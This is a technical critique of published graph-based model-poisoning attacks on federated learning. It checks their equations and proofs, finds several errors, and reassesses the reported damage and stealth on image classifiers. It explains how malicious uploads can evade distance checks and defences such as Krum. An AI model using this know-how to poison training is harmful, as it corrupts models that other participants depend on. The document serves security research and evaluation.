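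The 2023 attack works on whole local models, which makes the contrast much sharper. If the global model was (10, 10, 10), reversing the constant pattern also reverses the global model inside the upload, and the attacker sends (−12.30, −14.61, −9.88). The new global model would be about (5.7, 6.3, 5.8) instead of (11.7, 13.3, 11.0). But the malicious model would be 32 away from the new global model and the honest ones only 10 or 11, so a server with a distance threshold could easily reject it. If the attacker didn't reverse the constant pattern, the attack would be hard to detect but would do little harm.

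### Which row belongs to the attacker?

The 2023 paper includes a row for the attacker's own model in $X$, which would be the obvious row to upload. But $K$ and both bases have only $J$ rows, one for each benign client, so $U^{-1}X$ cannot be computed. The result $\hat X$ also has only $J$ rows. Li and colleagues repeat these equations in a later manuscript of the paper. The sizes match if the attacker leaves its own row out of $X$, but then no row of $\hat X$ corresponds to the attacker, and the paper gives no rule for choosing which row to upload.

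In the 2024 attack, attacker $j$ uploads row $j$, so the second attacker works from the second client's model. This rule fails when there are more attackers than overheard clients. With five attackers and only three overheard clients, the fourth and fifth attackers would have no row to upload.

### The version with a parameter graph

The 2024 attack begins by selecting which overheard clients to use. Li and colleagues set a variable $\beta_i$ to 1 if the attacker uses client $i$ and to 0 otherwise, and minimise

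$$\sum_i \beta_i\, d(w_i, \bar w)$$

where $\bar w$ is the average model and $d$ is Euclidean distance. As printed, the best solution is to use nobody, because the sum is then zero. Li and colleagues call this a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Their original optimisation problem does contain a limit on the total distance, but the selection step has no value to maximise.

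The attacker should presumably use as many clients, or as much data, as the limit allows. In the five-client example with benign values of 1.10, 1.18, 1.22 and 1.30, the distances from the average are 0.10, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.10. With a limit of 0.14, the attacker could use three clients but would have to omit one of the outer ones. Omitting it makes the benign clients look more alike than they are.

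The formula for the new global model also contains $\beta_i$, as though the server averaged only the clients the attacker selected. A server may well select clients, but an ordinary participant doesn't control which ones.

The attacker then measures the similarity of every pair of columns of $X$ to build an $M \times M$ graph for $M$ parameters. A linear classifier for 28 × 28 images has at least 784 parameters, so the graphs of 100 to 300 parameters in the experiments include only part of such a model. The equations treat $M$ as the length of the whole model and don't cover the remaining parameters.

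This version uses a variational autoencoder. For each parameter, the encoder produces a mean and a spread, then draws the parameter's code at random from the corresponding normal distribution. The rebuilt graph can therefore differ between draws, even if the overheard models stay the same. Training also penalises distributions that are far from a standard normal one.

*Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (2025) combines a variational autoencoder with a graph whose nodes are the clients' updates, so the autoencoder does not require a graph of parameters.

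### Matrices that do not fit

The 2024 paper copies the recombination from the client-graph attack without adapting it to the new graph. The basis $U$ now has one row and one column per parameter, while $X$ still has one row per client. With five clients and 100 parameters, $U^{-1}X$ would multiply a 100 × 100 matrix by a 5 × 100 matrix, which is impossible. The paper also gives the size of the basis as $J \times J$, but $J$ is its symbol for the number of attackers.

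To save time, Li and colleagues calculate only $k$ of the basis vectors. The shortened basis $U_k$ is an $M \times k$ matrix, which isn't square, so the inverse in their formula does not exist, though the transpose $U_k^\top$ could replace it.

Cai and colleagues corrected the order of multiplication in 2025:

$$S = XU, \qquad \hat X = S\,\hat U^\top$$

These sizes fit. Cai and colleagues use the full basis and apply the method to updates instead of whole models.

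The shortened basis in the 2024 paper causes another problem. Li and colleagues keep the vectors with the largest singular values, which for a Laplacian are those that vary most between strongly linked parameters. The constant pattern has an eigenvalue of zero, so the attacker drops it first. If the rebuilt graph were perfect and the attacker dropped only that pattern, A's update of (2, 4, 1) would become (−0.33, 1.67, −1.33), which is less than half as long. When all parameters are nearly equally similar, the other eigenvalues are almost the same, so chance largely determines which patterns the attacker keeps.

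### Rotating one overheard update

With the full basis and the corrected order, the two steps again combine into one:

$$\hat X = X U \hat U^\top = XR$$

$R$ is orthogonal, but it now multiplies $X$ from the right. Row $i$ of the result is

$$w^a = w_i R, \qquad \|w^a\| = \|w_i\|$$

The attacker takes one client's update and rotates it without changing its length. The other overheard clients affect the result only through the graph that determines the rotation. The rotated update can point in any direction, including the opposite one, but a server cannot detect the change by checking the lengths of updates.

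The client-graph attack mixes clients in the same way for every parameter, so it keeps the ratios between parameters. The parameter-graph attack mixes the parameters of a single client, which can destroy those ratios unless the graph is faithful. If $\hat K$ equals $K$ and the signs agree, $R$ is the identity matrix and the attacker sends the overheard update unchanged.

In the three-client example, parameters 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1.00, and parameter 3 has a similarity of 0.60 with each of them. Suppose the autoencoder estimates both 0.60 values correctly but underestimates the similarity between parameters 1 and 2. As long as that estimate is above 0.60, the basis vectors and their order don't change, and the attacker sends client A's honest update of (2, 4, 1). If the estimate is below 0.60, two eigenvalues swap order, so the attacker pairs two features with the wrong basis vectors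 and sends (2.91, 0.60, 3.49).

This update has the right length, but parameter 2 now changes the least instead of the most. The update's cosine similarities to A, B and C are 0.56, 0.81 and 0.40, whereas the lowest similarity between two benign clients is 0.75. Changing the estimate from 0.61 to 0.59 turns an honest update into a suspicious one, so the attacker can't adjust the damage gradually, at least in this example.

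When the rotation is applied to whole local models, as in the 2024 paper, it also rotates the global model that each one contains, so it can scramble everything the clients have learned so far instead of only the latest changes. This could do a lot of harm, but the malicious model may then be up to twice its own length away from the honest one.

### What the decoder and the basis get wrong

These difficulties concern the published equations. The experiments may have avoided some of the difficulties, since a working program has to fix the sizes of its matrices. Li and colleagues named public code repositories for both attacks.

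The sigmoid function produces only positive numbers, so the decoder cannot rebuild a negative similarity. This doesn't matter for graphs of 0s and 1s, where the output is the probability that an edge exists, and it matters little for a client graph of whole models, where the similarities are usually close to 1. But in a parameter graph of whole models, two parameters with opposite signs in the global model have a similarity close to −1, and the closest the decoder can get is 0, which means no relation.

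Negative similarities can also make the encoder fail, because it divides by the square roots of the row sums. In a model with one negative and two positive parameters, the negative parameter's row in $K+I$ sums to about 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the encoder divides by a number close to zero. With more positive parameters, the sum is negative and has no real square root.

The arbitrary signs are a larger problem in the parameter graph because there are more of them. A graph with 100 parameters has 100 basis vectors, and therefore $2^{100}$ combinations of signs. The attack depends on comparing two different graphs, whose signs may not match, although the same software would normally give identical signs for identical graphs.

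The basis is also unstable when eigenvalues are close together. If the Laplacian changes by a small amount $\delta L$, each eigenvector $u_i$ with eigenvalue $\ell_i$ changes by approximately

$$\delta u_i = \sum_{j\ne i} \frac{u_j^\top\,\delta L\,u_i}{\ell_i-\ell_j}\,u_j$$

The formula for the change in an eigenvector divides by the difference between two eigenvalues, so a small gap makes the change large. For the three whole local models in the earlier example, the client similarities are 0.995, 0.999 and 0.990, and the two non-zero eigenvalues are 2.992 and 2.976. If the decoder outputs 1.000 instead of 0.990 for clients B and C, an error a neural network could easily make, the basis vectors turn by about 50 degrees. The same formula affects training, because the 2023 attack has to compute how the autoencoder's weights affect the malicious model through these eigenvectors.

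### Good or bad reconstruction

A graph autoencoder normally learns to rebuild its input by maximising $\mathbb E[\log p(K\mid Z)]$, the log-likelihood of the real graph given the codes. Li and colleagues' 2023 paper defines its reconstruction loss $\phi_{\text{loss}}$ as a log-likelihood without a minus sign, but describes the encoder and decoder as minimising it. Minimising the loss as written would make the reconstruction as bad as possible.

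The full training objective in that paper is to maximise

$$F(w^g) + \lambda\,\big(d_T - d(w^a, w^g)\big) - \phi_{\text{loss}}$$

where $F$ is the global loss and $d_T$ is the distance limit. If the definition of $\phi_{\text{loss}}$ merely lacks a minus sign, this objective makes sense. The attacker tries to increase the global loss, stay close to the global model and rebuild the graph faithfully, all at the same time. However, the algorithm calls the whole expression a "reconstruction loss" and maximises it, which makes the intention hard to follow.

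The 2024 paper trains its autoencoder to maximise a different quantity:

$$\eta_{\text{loss}} = \mathbb E\big[\log p(\hat K\mid Z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the codes' distribution is from the standard normal. The formula is the usual objective of a variational autoencoder, except that it uses the rebuilt graph where the real one belongs, and maximising it gives a good reconstruction. But Li and colleagues say they maximise it because the attacker wants to disorient the training, as if a larger value meant a worse reconstruction. Cai and colleagues put the real graph back into the formula and maximise it, no longer calling it a loss, so their reconstruction should clearly be good.

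As printed, the 2024 and 2025 algorithms do not train the autoencoder to make the upload harmful, because its objective contains neither the global loss nor $\lambda$. Better training brings the rebuilt graph closer to the real one and the malicious update closer to an honest one. Both papers state that the attacker chooses the model that maximises the global loss minus a distance penalty, but the listed steps do not include this maximisation. Any damage would have to come from reconstruction errors, mismatched signs and order, or the shortened basis.

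Some of the same researchers have since described the earlier graph attacks less favourably. A comparison table in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks those attacks as not preserving the patterns of benign updates, although preserving them was the main reason for using a graph.

### Measuring harm without data

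The 2023 objective does contain the global loss $F$, but the attacker has no data with which to calculate it. The loss that each client minimises in those experiments is

$$F_j(w) = \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i \max\{0,\; 1 - y_i(b_j + w^\top x_i)\}$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $b_j$ an offset and $n_j$ the number of examples. The attacker can calculate the first term, which depends only on the size of the parameters. The second measures classification errors and requires the images and labels. None of the steps in the algorithm provides a substitute for them.

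The 2024 paper makes this worse. Its global loss evaluates each benign client's loss at that client's own local model instead of at the new global model, so those losses no longer depend on what the attacker sends. The attacker can influence only its own claimed loss, and it could make the sum as large as it liked without harming anyone.

An attacker could estimate the loss on its own data or on data reconstructed from leaked updates, as in the attacks described earlier, but the attack would then no longer be data-free. It could instead pursue a goal that depends only on the models. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Biasing Federated Learning with A New Adversarial Graph Attention Network*, use the same decoder and recombination to make the global model unfair to some clients. Their attacker maximises the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between a client's model and the global model.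 This requires no access to the benign clients' data, although their attacker does have its own.

### The multiplier moves the wrong way

The multiplier $\lambda$ should keep the malicious model within the distance limit. If the model is too far from the global model, $\lambda$ should rise so that distance costs more in the next round. If the model is well within the limit, $\lambda$ can fall. With a step size $\varepsilon$, the standard rule for the 2023 objective would be

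$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_t + \varepsilon\,(d - d_T)\}$$

All four papers that print an update rule for $\lambda$, from 2023 to 2025, have a minus sign where the standard rule has a plus sign. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the step size is 0.1, the limit is 2 and the malicious model is at a distance of 3. The standard rule raises $\lambda$ to 1.1, but the printed rule lowers it to 0.9. Under the printed rule, the penalty would disappear after ten rounds if the model stayed at that distance, but would keep growing if the attacker stayed within the limit.

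In the 2023 attack, where $\lambda$ is part of the training objective, this error would gradually remove the only term that keeps the malicious model close to the global one. In the 2024 and 2025 algorithms it would make no difference, because the attacker updates $\lambda$ in every round but never uses it to build the malicious model.

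## Measured damage and detectability on image classifiers

The published equations don't determine how much harm either graph attack should do, so the evidence that the attacks work comes from experiments. Li and colleagues tested both on support vector machines trained to classify small images from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. *Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests a related attack. "EdgeIoT" refers to small connected devices that work with a nearby server.

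| | Client-graph attack (2023) | Parameter-graph attack (2024) | EdgeIoT attack (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Support vector machine | Support vector machine | Not stated |
| Datasets | MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 | The same three | FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 |
| Benign clients | 5 to 25 | 3 to 30 | 5 |
| Attackers | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Rounds plotted | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Server's rule | Weighted average | Weighted average | Weighted average |
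| Compared with | Fake client, plain variational autoencoder | Fake client, random noise | An unnamed earlier attack |

### Accuracy under the client-graph attack

With five benign clients and one attacker, the global model's accuracy fluctuated around 82% on MNIST, 81% on FashionMNIST and 25% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues report that accuracy quickly reached 96% without an attack. The attack therefore appears to have lowered accuracy by about 14, 15 and 71 percentage points.

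The last of these is almost certainly too large. The plot of global accuracy has a line for each of the three datasets under attack but only one attack-free line, and the paper doesn't say which dataset that line belongs to. It is unlikely to be CIFAR-10, because a linear classifier on raw pixels usually reaches only about 40% accuracy on that dataset. Another experiment in the paper has a separate attack-free line for each dataset. With 15 benign clients, the attack lowered their average accuracy by about 20 points on MNIST, 37 on FashionMNIST and 12 on CIFAR-10, so the loss on CIFAR-10 was the smallest of the three instead of the largest. The paper doesn't make clear whether this experiment used two attackers (12% of all clients) or six (29%).

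The damage varied widely between clients. On MNIST, one client's accuracy fell from 75% to 55% and another's from 92% to 59%. On FashionMNIST, two clients lost 37 and 24 percentage points, while two others may have improved slightly, though more slowly than without an attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell below 50% for "all four" clients, according to the text, although the experiment has five benign clients.

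The number of classes the models had to tell apart is also unclear. The printed loss function is for two classes, and the paper's illustration uses 15 images from each of two classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. With two classes, a global accuracy of 25% would be worse than the 50% expected from guessing. With ten classes, 25% is plausible, but the paper also reports that all clients stayed above 50% on CIFAR-10 under the rival attack. A linear classifier doesn't normally reach that accuracy even without an attacker.

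That rival attack uses a fake client that sends made-up models. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy from 91% to 80%, and on FashionMNIST the clients' accuracy stayed between 50% and 80%. Li and colleagues cite an attack on intrusion detection as its source, but elsewhere in the same section they say that attack injects malicious traffic into training data, which is data poisoning. They don't give a formula for the fake models or state how strongly the attacker scaled them.

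The strength matters because fake clients can do far more damage than this. In Mouri and colleagues' tests, MPAF lowered accuracy on MNIST by 85 points under plain averaging, with 20% of the clients fake instead of the 17% here. The models in the two tests differ, but outperforming a fake-client attack that lowers accuracy by only 11 points isn't strong evidence for the graph attack.

### Using 100 to 300 parameters

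For the 2024 attack, Li and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the graph. With five benign clients, two attackers and 100 parameters, the clients' accuracy on FashionMNIST settled at 80%. With 300 parameters, it kept swinging between 50% and 80%. They conclude that a larger graph captures the correlations more completely.

A simpler possible explanation is that the attacker can damage three times as many parameters when its graph grows from 100 to 300, if it alters only the parameters in that graph. One could separate the two effects by varying the size of the graph the autoencoder learns from while keeping the number of altered parameters fixed, but the paper has no such test.

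The attack did modest damage to the global model. On CIFAR-10 with 300 parameters, the model's accuracy stayed around 58%, compared with 25% under the 2023 attack, which used one attacker instead of two. Li and colleagues explain that a large drop could reveal the attacker. But nothing in the method would make the attacker hold back for this reason, because its stated aim is to maximise the global loss and its optimisation problem limits only distance.

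Adding attackers also had little effect. With three benign clients and 300 parameters, going from one attacker to five (25% to 63% of the clients) lowered average accuracy by about 5 points on MNIST, 12 on FashionMNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. This is surprising because attackers who control most of the weight in a plain average can normally set the global model to almost anything.

The margins over the fake-client attack were as follows, in percentage points of accuracy:

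| Clients | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 benign, 5 attackers | Not stated | 10 | 20 |
| 5 benign, 5 attackers | 6 | 5 | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, adding two benign clients reduced the margin from 20 points to 5. Because the comparison is so sensitive to the set-up, it needs more than one pair of numbers to support it, particularly when the clients' accuracy can change by 30 points between rounds.

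The most informative comparison is with a random noise attack, in which the malicious client adds normally distributed noise, multiplied by a scaling factor, to the global model it has received and sends the result. The client doesn't have to overhear anything or train a neural network. In the tests with five attackers, random noise lowered accuracy more than either the graph attack or the fake client did.

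Li and colleagues point out that the noisy models lay much farther from the global model, which would make them easier to detect. That is a fair defence of the graph attack, but it means the case for overhearing depends entirely on stealth. A noise attacker could also reduce its scaling factor until its models were as close to the global model as the graph attack's. Comparing the two attacks at equal distance would show whether the graph gives a more harmful direction than chance does, but the paper doesn't do this.

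### The EdgeIoT study

The 2025 attack also overhears benign models, links them in a graph and uses a neural network to produce a malicious model. It limits the malicious model's distance from each benign model instead of from the global model. With five benign clients and two attackers, accuracy fluctuated between 50% and 70% on CIFAR-10 and between 50% and 80% on FashionMNIST.

Li and colleagues call this a marked drop, but they don't report accuracy without the attack, so the size of the drop is unknown. They also don't name the type of model. If it was a linear classifier with ten classes, 50% to 70% on CIFAR-10 would be unusually high. The FashionMNIST range is the same as in the 2024 paper, which used the same numbers of benign clients and attackers in that test.

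The description of the method also has gaps. The loss that trains the network doesn't compare its output with the real graph, so the paper gives no reason why the network would reproduce the benign correlations. The loss also takes the logarithm of an activation function's output, which is undefined when that output is negative. The hyperbolic tangent, one of the functions the paper suggests, can give negative outputs. As in the earlier graph attacks, the attacker has no data for calculating the global loss it is meant to maximise.

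### Closer to the global model than honest clients

All three studies plot the Euclidean distance between each client's model and the global model. In every plot for a graph attack, the malicious model is closer to the global model than the benign ones are. Li and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 with five benign clients and three attackers, and the EdgeIoT study found it with the same numbers of each. The result holds for the 2023 attack on all three datasets, with one attacker among five clients.

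The fake client's models lay farther away than the benign ones, but not by a consistent amount. In a later manuscript of the 2023 paper, Li and colleagues plot the distances on axes with these upper ends:

| Dataset | Graph attack | Fake client |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.008 | 35 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.014 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On MNIST, the axis of the fake client's plot extends more than 4,000 times as far as the graph attack's, but on CIFAR-10 it is shorter. The fake client could still stand out from the benign clients in its own experiment, but a fixed threshold of 0.03 would have accepted every model in both CIFAR-10 plots.

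The distances also limit the damage. As the first section showed, an attacker with a fifth of the weight in a plain average moves the global model by only a quarter of the distance between the attacker's model and the global model. On MNIST, that is at most 0.002 per round. Even if every shift over 100 rounds went in the same direction and honest training corrected none of them, the total would be at most 0.2.

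The paper doesn't give the size of the model's parameters, so we can't tell whether 0.2 is large. But the small distances are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. If every local model is within 0.008 of the global model, all the models should classify a shared test set nearly the same way. Yet accuracy fell to 55% and 59% for two MNIST clients, while the global model's fluctuated around 82%. The parameters may have been tiny, the clients may have used different test images, or the distances and accuracies may come from different runs.

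### Why a copied model would also look stealthy

A malicious model can be closer to the global model than honest ones without doing any harm. Suppose again that the benign models are $w_j = c + e_j$, with a common part $c$ and perpendicular deviations of length $r$, and that there are four of them. The attacker overhears the first model and sends an exact copy. The server averages the five models:

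$$w^g = c + \tfrac15\,(2e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4)$$

The copy and the original are both $0.69r$ from this average, while the other three benign models are $0.94r$ away. By distance, the copy looks more benign than most of the benign models because the average counts its deviation twice. Its only effect is to give one client's data more influence.

Malicious models that aren't copies can be at the same distance. As the previous section explained, the client-graph attack can only send a weighted sum of the overheard models, with coefficients whose squares add up to 1. If the coefficients themselves also add up to 1, the malicious model is always $0.69r$ from the new global model, while the root mean square of the benign models' distances is $0.88r$. Under these assumptions, the closeness that Li and colleagues measured follows from how the attacker combines the models and doesn't require a well-trained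 autoencoder.

Coefficients that add up to −1 would normally put the malicious model much farther away, so the small measured distances suggest that the attacker sent models that kept $c$ in full. That would explain why the uploads were hard to detect, but not why they did so much damage.

Li and colleagues compare their graph-based attack with one that uses a plain variational autoencoder. With five clients on MNIST, the plain version also made the clients' accuracy fluctuate, but its malicious models were much farther from the global model than the benign ones. In the later manuscript, the distance axis extends to 0.15 for this test and to 0.008 for the graph attack. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the graph structure, which a plain autoencoder doesn't capture.

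But the two attacks also build their uploads differently. A plain autoencoder generates new parameter values, while the graph attack recombines existing models. A fairer test of the graph would keep the recombination but replace the learned graph with a random one. If the malicious models stayed just as close, the learned graph would not explain their closeness.

### The defences that Li and colleagues ran

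None of the three studies tested a robust aggregation rule such as Krum, the trimmed mean or the median. In every experiment, the server simply averages the models. In the 2023 and 2024 papers, Li and colleagues name Krum and Multi-Krum as rules a server might use, and they argue that a malicious model near the global one would pass.

Judging by the reported results, Li and colleagues didn't run a distance filter either. Both papers promise a detection rate but report only distances. A detection rate would require a threshold and the shares of malicious and benign models it rejects. The abstract of the 2023 paper nevertheless claims that "existing defense mechanisms fail to detect" the attack.

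The distances make it plausible that the malicious models would pass a simple upper limit on distance, though a server could treat unusual closeness as suspicious. They are less informative about Krum, which compares the clients' models with each other. In the copying example, Krum would select the copy or its original, because each has a neighbour at distance zero. The attacker would then have defeated Krum in a sense, but the new global model would be an honest client's model.

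An attack has to both pass the server's check and do harm, so a convincing test would measure accuracy while the defence is running. The experiments instead measured accuracy with a server that accepts every update, and assessed stealth using distances that were not used to reject any.

### What the convergence theorem claims

Li and colleagues also say in the 2023 paper's abstract that they have rigorously proved that training under attack converges "with a considerably large optimality gap", meaning that it settles on a model clearly worse than the best one.

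Let $F$ be the global loss, $F^*$ its lowest possible value and $w_t$ the global model after $t$ rounds. With $D$ for the total amount of data that the clients report and $D_a$ for the amount that the attacker claims, the attacker's weight is $\alpha = D_a/D$. In this notation, the theorem simplifies to

$$F(w_t)-F^* \le \Theta\,\zeta^t + (1-\zeta^t)\,\alpha F^{\max}, \qquad \zeta = 1-\frac{\rho\eta}{(1-\alpha)^2}$$

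where $\Theta$ is the gap at the start, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $F^{\max}$ is the highest loss that the malicious model itself can have. The constant $\rho$ comes from an assumption known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the loss to slope steeply wherever it is far above its minimum.

If $\zeta$ is between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks to nothing and the bound approaches $\alpha F^{\max}$, or $(D_a/D)F^{\max}$ in the original notation. The text gives a different limit:

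$$\frac{2D_aL_cd_T}{D-D_a}$$

Here $d_T$ is the distance threshold and $L_c$ limits how fast the loss can change as the model's parameters change. Neither appears in the theorem's formula, and $L_c$ doesn't appear in the proof either.

The stated limit resembles a bound one can prove directly. The attacker can move the global model by at most $\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}d_T$ in one round, so it can raise the loss by at most $L_c$ times that amount, which is half the stated limit. This single-round bound doesn't apply to the result of many rounds, because the shifts can accumulate.

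### Four errors in the proof

The first step of the proof is meant to show that the loss falls in every round. This step requires an upper limit on the average squared length of the combined gradient, which the proof derives from Jensen's inequality, stated as $\mathbb E(x^2)\le(\mathbb E x)^2$. The inequality goes the other way. If $x$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average of $x^2$ is 5, but the square of the average is 4. The difference is the variance, which the proof's limit leaves out. The theorem assumes a limit on the size of the benign clients' gradients, which could partly repair this step, but the proof never uses that assumption.

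The same step has a more basic problem, because it replaces the change in the malicious model with a gradient step on the attacker's claimed data. It also assumes that the malicious and benign gradients together average out to the true gradient of the global loss. In effect, the attacker trains honestly. The proof then concludes that

$$\mathbb E[F(w_{t+1})] \le \mathbb E[F(w_t)] - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2$$

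If this were true, the expected loss could never rise from one round to the next. That contradicts the experiments, in which accuracy falls as the attack goes on.

Next, the proof derives an upper limit on the length of the gradient under attack (equation 33 in the paper) and substitutes it into the inequality above (equation 34b). But the squared gradient there has a minus sign in front of it, so this step would need a lower limit. For example, if the gradient has length 1 and the upper limit is 3, the loss falls by at least $\eta/2$, but the substitution wrongly raises this guaranteed decrease to $9\eta/2$.

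Because of this mistake, the formula implies that a powerful attacker makes the first term shrink much faster, which is absurd. If $\rho\eta$ is 0.1, $\zeta$ is 0.9 without an attacker and 0.6 when the attacker has half the total weight. After ten rounds, 35% of the initial gap would remain in the first term without the attacker, but less than 1% with it.

The fourth error is in equation 36, which splits the loss of the poisoned global model into a benign and a malicious part. Li and colleagues justify it by the fact that the loss is convex, meaning that the loss at a weighted average of two models is no higher than the weighted average of their losses. Equation 36 instead requires

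$$F(x+\alpha y) \le F(x) + \alpha F(y)$$

where $y$ is the malicious model and $x$ is the weighted sum of the benign ones. The weights in $x$ add up to $1-\alpha$, so $x$ isn't an average. For the convex function $F(z)=z^2$, with $x=0.5$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $y=1$, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.75. The inequality would hold if $F(x)$ were replaced by $F(\bar w)$, the loss of the true benign average, because the loss is never negative. But an earlier step in the proof relies on the other definition.

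The theorem also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly. The support vector machines in the experiments don't satisfy this, because the slope of their loss jumps when an example crosses the classification margin.

Li and colleagues repeat the theorem, the proof and the stated limit in the later manuscript, which includes author biographies and other additions typical of a final version. The article in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* therefore probably contains the same errors.

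Even a correct proof of this theorem wouldn't show that the attack does damage, because the theorem only gives an upper bound on the gap, and a gap of zero also satisfies it. To prove harm, Li and colleagues would need a lower bound showing that the loss stays at least a certain amount above its minimum whatever the benign clients do.

### Small models and missing comparisons

A support vector machine is a reasonable first test because its loss is convex and anyone can retrain it quickly, but it is much simpler than the neural networks that most federated systems train. Li and colleagues argue that the attack would work the same way on neural networks, since it needs only the overheard models and their similarities. The same calculation does apply, but the damage could be quite different, and neither paper measures it on a neural network.

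The comparisons also leave out the strongest competing attacks, such as Min-Max, Min-Sum and the reversed average, which an attacker could compute from the same overheard models. Without them, the experiments can't show whether using the graph improves on attacks that need only an average and a few distances.

It is also hard to tell how much of the reported damage is due to chance. The 2023 paper doesn't say how many times Li and colleagues repeated each experiment and gives no error margins. The 2024 paper lists five-fold cross-validation among its settings, and its plot of global accuracy includes standard deviations, but the text doesn't explain whether these were calculated across repeated runs, folds or rounds. Repeating the experiments is especially important for these attacks because the upload can depend on the arbitrary signs of the basis vectors.

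The large drops, such as the 37-point drop on FashionMNIST, are unlikely to be due to chance alone, so something in those experiments probably disrupted training. The 5-point margins over the fake client are much weaker evidence.

The three studies don't independently confirm each other, because Kai Li and Wei Ni co-wrote all three. Another group could use the public code for the 2023 and 2024 attacks to check which equations the programs actually use, replace the learned graph with a random one, and run both versions against Krum and the trimmed mean.

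## How the number of overheard clients changes the attack

An attacker near many benign clients can overhear more models than one near a single device. Li and colleagues tested how much this helps in both of their main graph attacks. They plotted the average accuracy of the local models against the number of benign clients the attacker overhears, and accuracy fell as that number rose:

| | Clients overheard | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
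|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-graph attack (2023) | 3 to 25 | 13.6% | 11.2% | 16.4% |
| Parameter-graph attack (2024) | 1 to 25 | 27.4% | 32.3% | 24.9% |

Neither paper states whether these falls are relative or in percentage points. If accuracy started at 80%, a fall of 32.3 points would take it to 47.7%, but a relative fall of 32.3% would take it only to 54.2%. Percentage points seem the more natural reading, but confirming this would require the accuracy at either end of the range, which the text doesn't give.

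The text also gives no values between the two ends and describes the fall only as a general trend, so accuracy may have risen at some steps. Comparing the two papers weakly suggests that the first few clients matter most. If the attacks were otherwise alike, the fall from three clients to 25 would make up about half of the fall from one to 25 on MNIST, a third on FashionMNIST and two thirds on CIFAR-10. If every extra client did equal damage, that share would be 92%. But the attacks use different graphs, and the order of the datasets also differs, with FashionMNIST showing the smallest fall in 2023 and the largest in 2024.

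### Four quantities that can change together

The result of such a test could depend on the number of clients overheard, the total number of benign clients, the number of attackers, and the number of parameters in the graph. Measuring the effect of overhearing more clients requires holding the other three numbers constant.

Li and colleagues don't state the total number of benign clients in the 2023 test. The test presumably had one attacker, since they use one unless they say otherwise. For the 2024 test, Li and colleagues don't state the total number of benign clients, the number of attackers, or whether the graph had 100, 200 or 300 parameters.

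The total number of clients matters a great deal. In another 2023 experiment, Li and colleagues kept two attackers while raising the number of benign clients from 5 to 25. The attackers' share of all clients fell from 29% to 7%, and average accuracy gradually rose on all three datasets. Their algorithm has the attacker overhear every benign client, so the number overheard presumably also rose from 5 to 25. If so, the attackers lost more from being outnumbered than they gained from the extra models.

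The 2024 paper has a similar result. With five attackers, accuracy rose as the number of benign clients went from 5 to 30, whether the attackers used the graph, fake models or random noise. The noise attackers don't overhear anything, so overhearing can't explain their loss of influence.

These results help narrow down how many clients and attackers the overhearing tests used. If the total number of clients had grown with the number overheard while a single attacker remained, the attacker's share would have fallen from a quarter to 1/26, and accuracy should have risen, as it did in the experiment with two attackers. Accuracy fell, so either the total stayed constant at 25 or more, or the number of attackers grew too, which would lower accuracy by itself. A constant total seems more likely, particularly in 2024, where a growing total would have started with a single benign client.

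If the total number of clients stayed constant, the results are hard to reconcile. One attacker among 26 equally weighted clients has less than 4% of the weight. On CIFAR-10, overhearing 25 clients instead of three reportedly lowered accuracy by 16.4%, so the whole attack must have lowered it by at least that much. Yet in the same paper, an attack with at least two attackers and only 15 benign clients lowered accuracy by about 12%. The attacker with the smaller share of the weight appears to have done more damage. An undisclosed difference between the experiments, such as a larger claimed dataset, might explain this, but so might random variation between runs.

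### Estimating the average from a sample

Overhearing more clients should help the attacker, because many attacks start from the average of the benign updates, and a larger sample gives a better estimate of that average.

Suppose that $N$ benign clients send values for one parameter, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker overhears $n$ of them at random and uses their average as its estimate of $\mu$. If the $n$ values were independent, the variance of this estimate would be $\sigma^2/n$. But the attacker can't draw the same client twice, and the deviations of all $N$ clients from their mean add up to zero. A client above the mean therefore makes it slightly more likely that the next one is below it, and any two draws have a covariance of $-\sigma^2/(N-1)$. Adding up the $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances gives

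$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n^2}\left(n\sigma^2 - \frac{n(n-1)\,\sigma^2}{N-1}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

and the typical error is the square root of this:

$$\mathrm{error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The four benign clients in the earlier example returned 1.10, 1.18, 1.22 and 1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.072. An attacker who overhears one of them typically misestimates the mean of 1.20 by 0.072. The typical error falls to 0.042 with two clients, 0.024 with three and zero with all four.

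The next table gives the error for 25 benign clients. It also applies the same correction to the earlier estimate for Min-Sum, the attack that pushes a malicious update as far from the benign average as the most distant honest update. The largest push is then

$$\gamma = r\sqrt{\frac{N(n-1)}{n(N-1)}}$$

where $r$ is the distance of each honest update from the average.

| Clients overheard | Error of the estimated mean | Largest Min-Sum push |
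|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00$\sigma$ | 0 |
| 3 | 0.55$\sigma$ | 0.83$r$ |
| 5 | 0.41$\sigma$ | 0.91$r$ |
| 10 | 0.25$\sigma$ | 0.97$r$ |
| 25 | 0 | 1.00$r$ |

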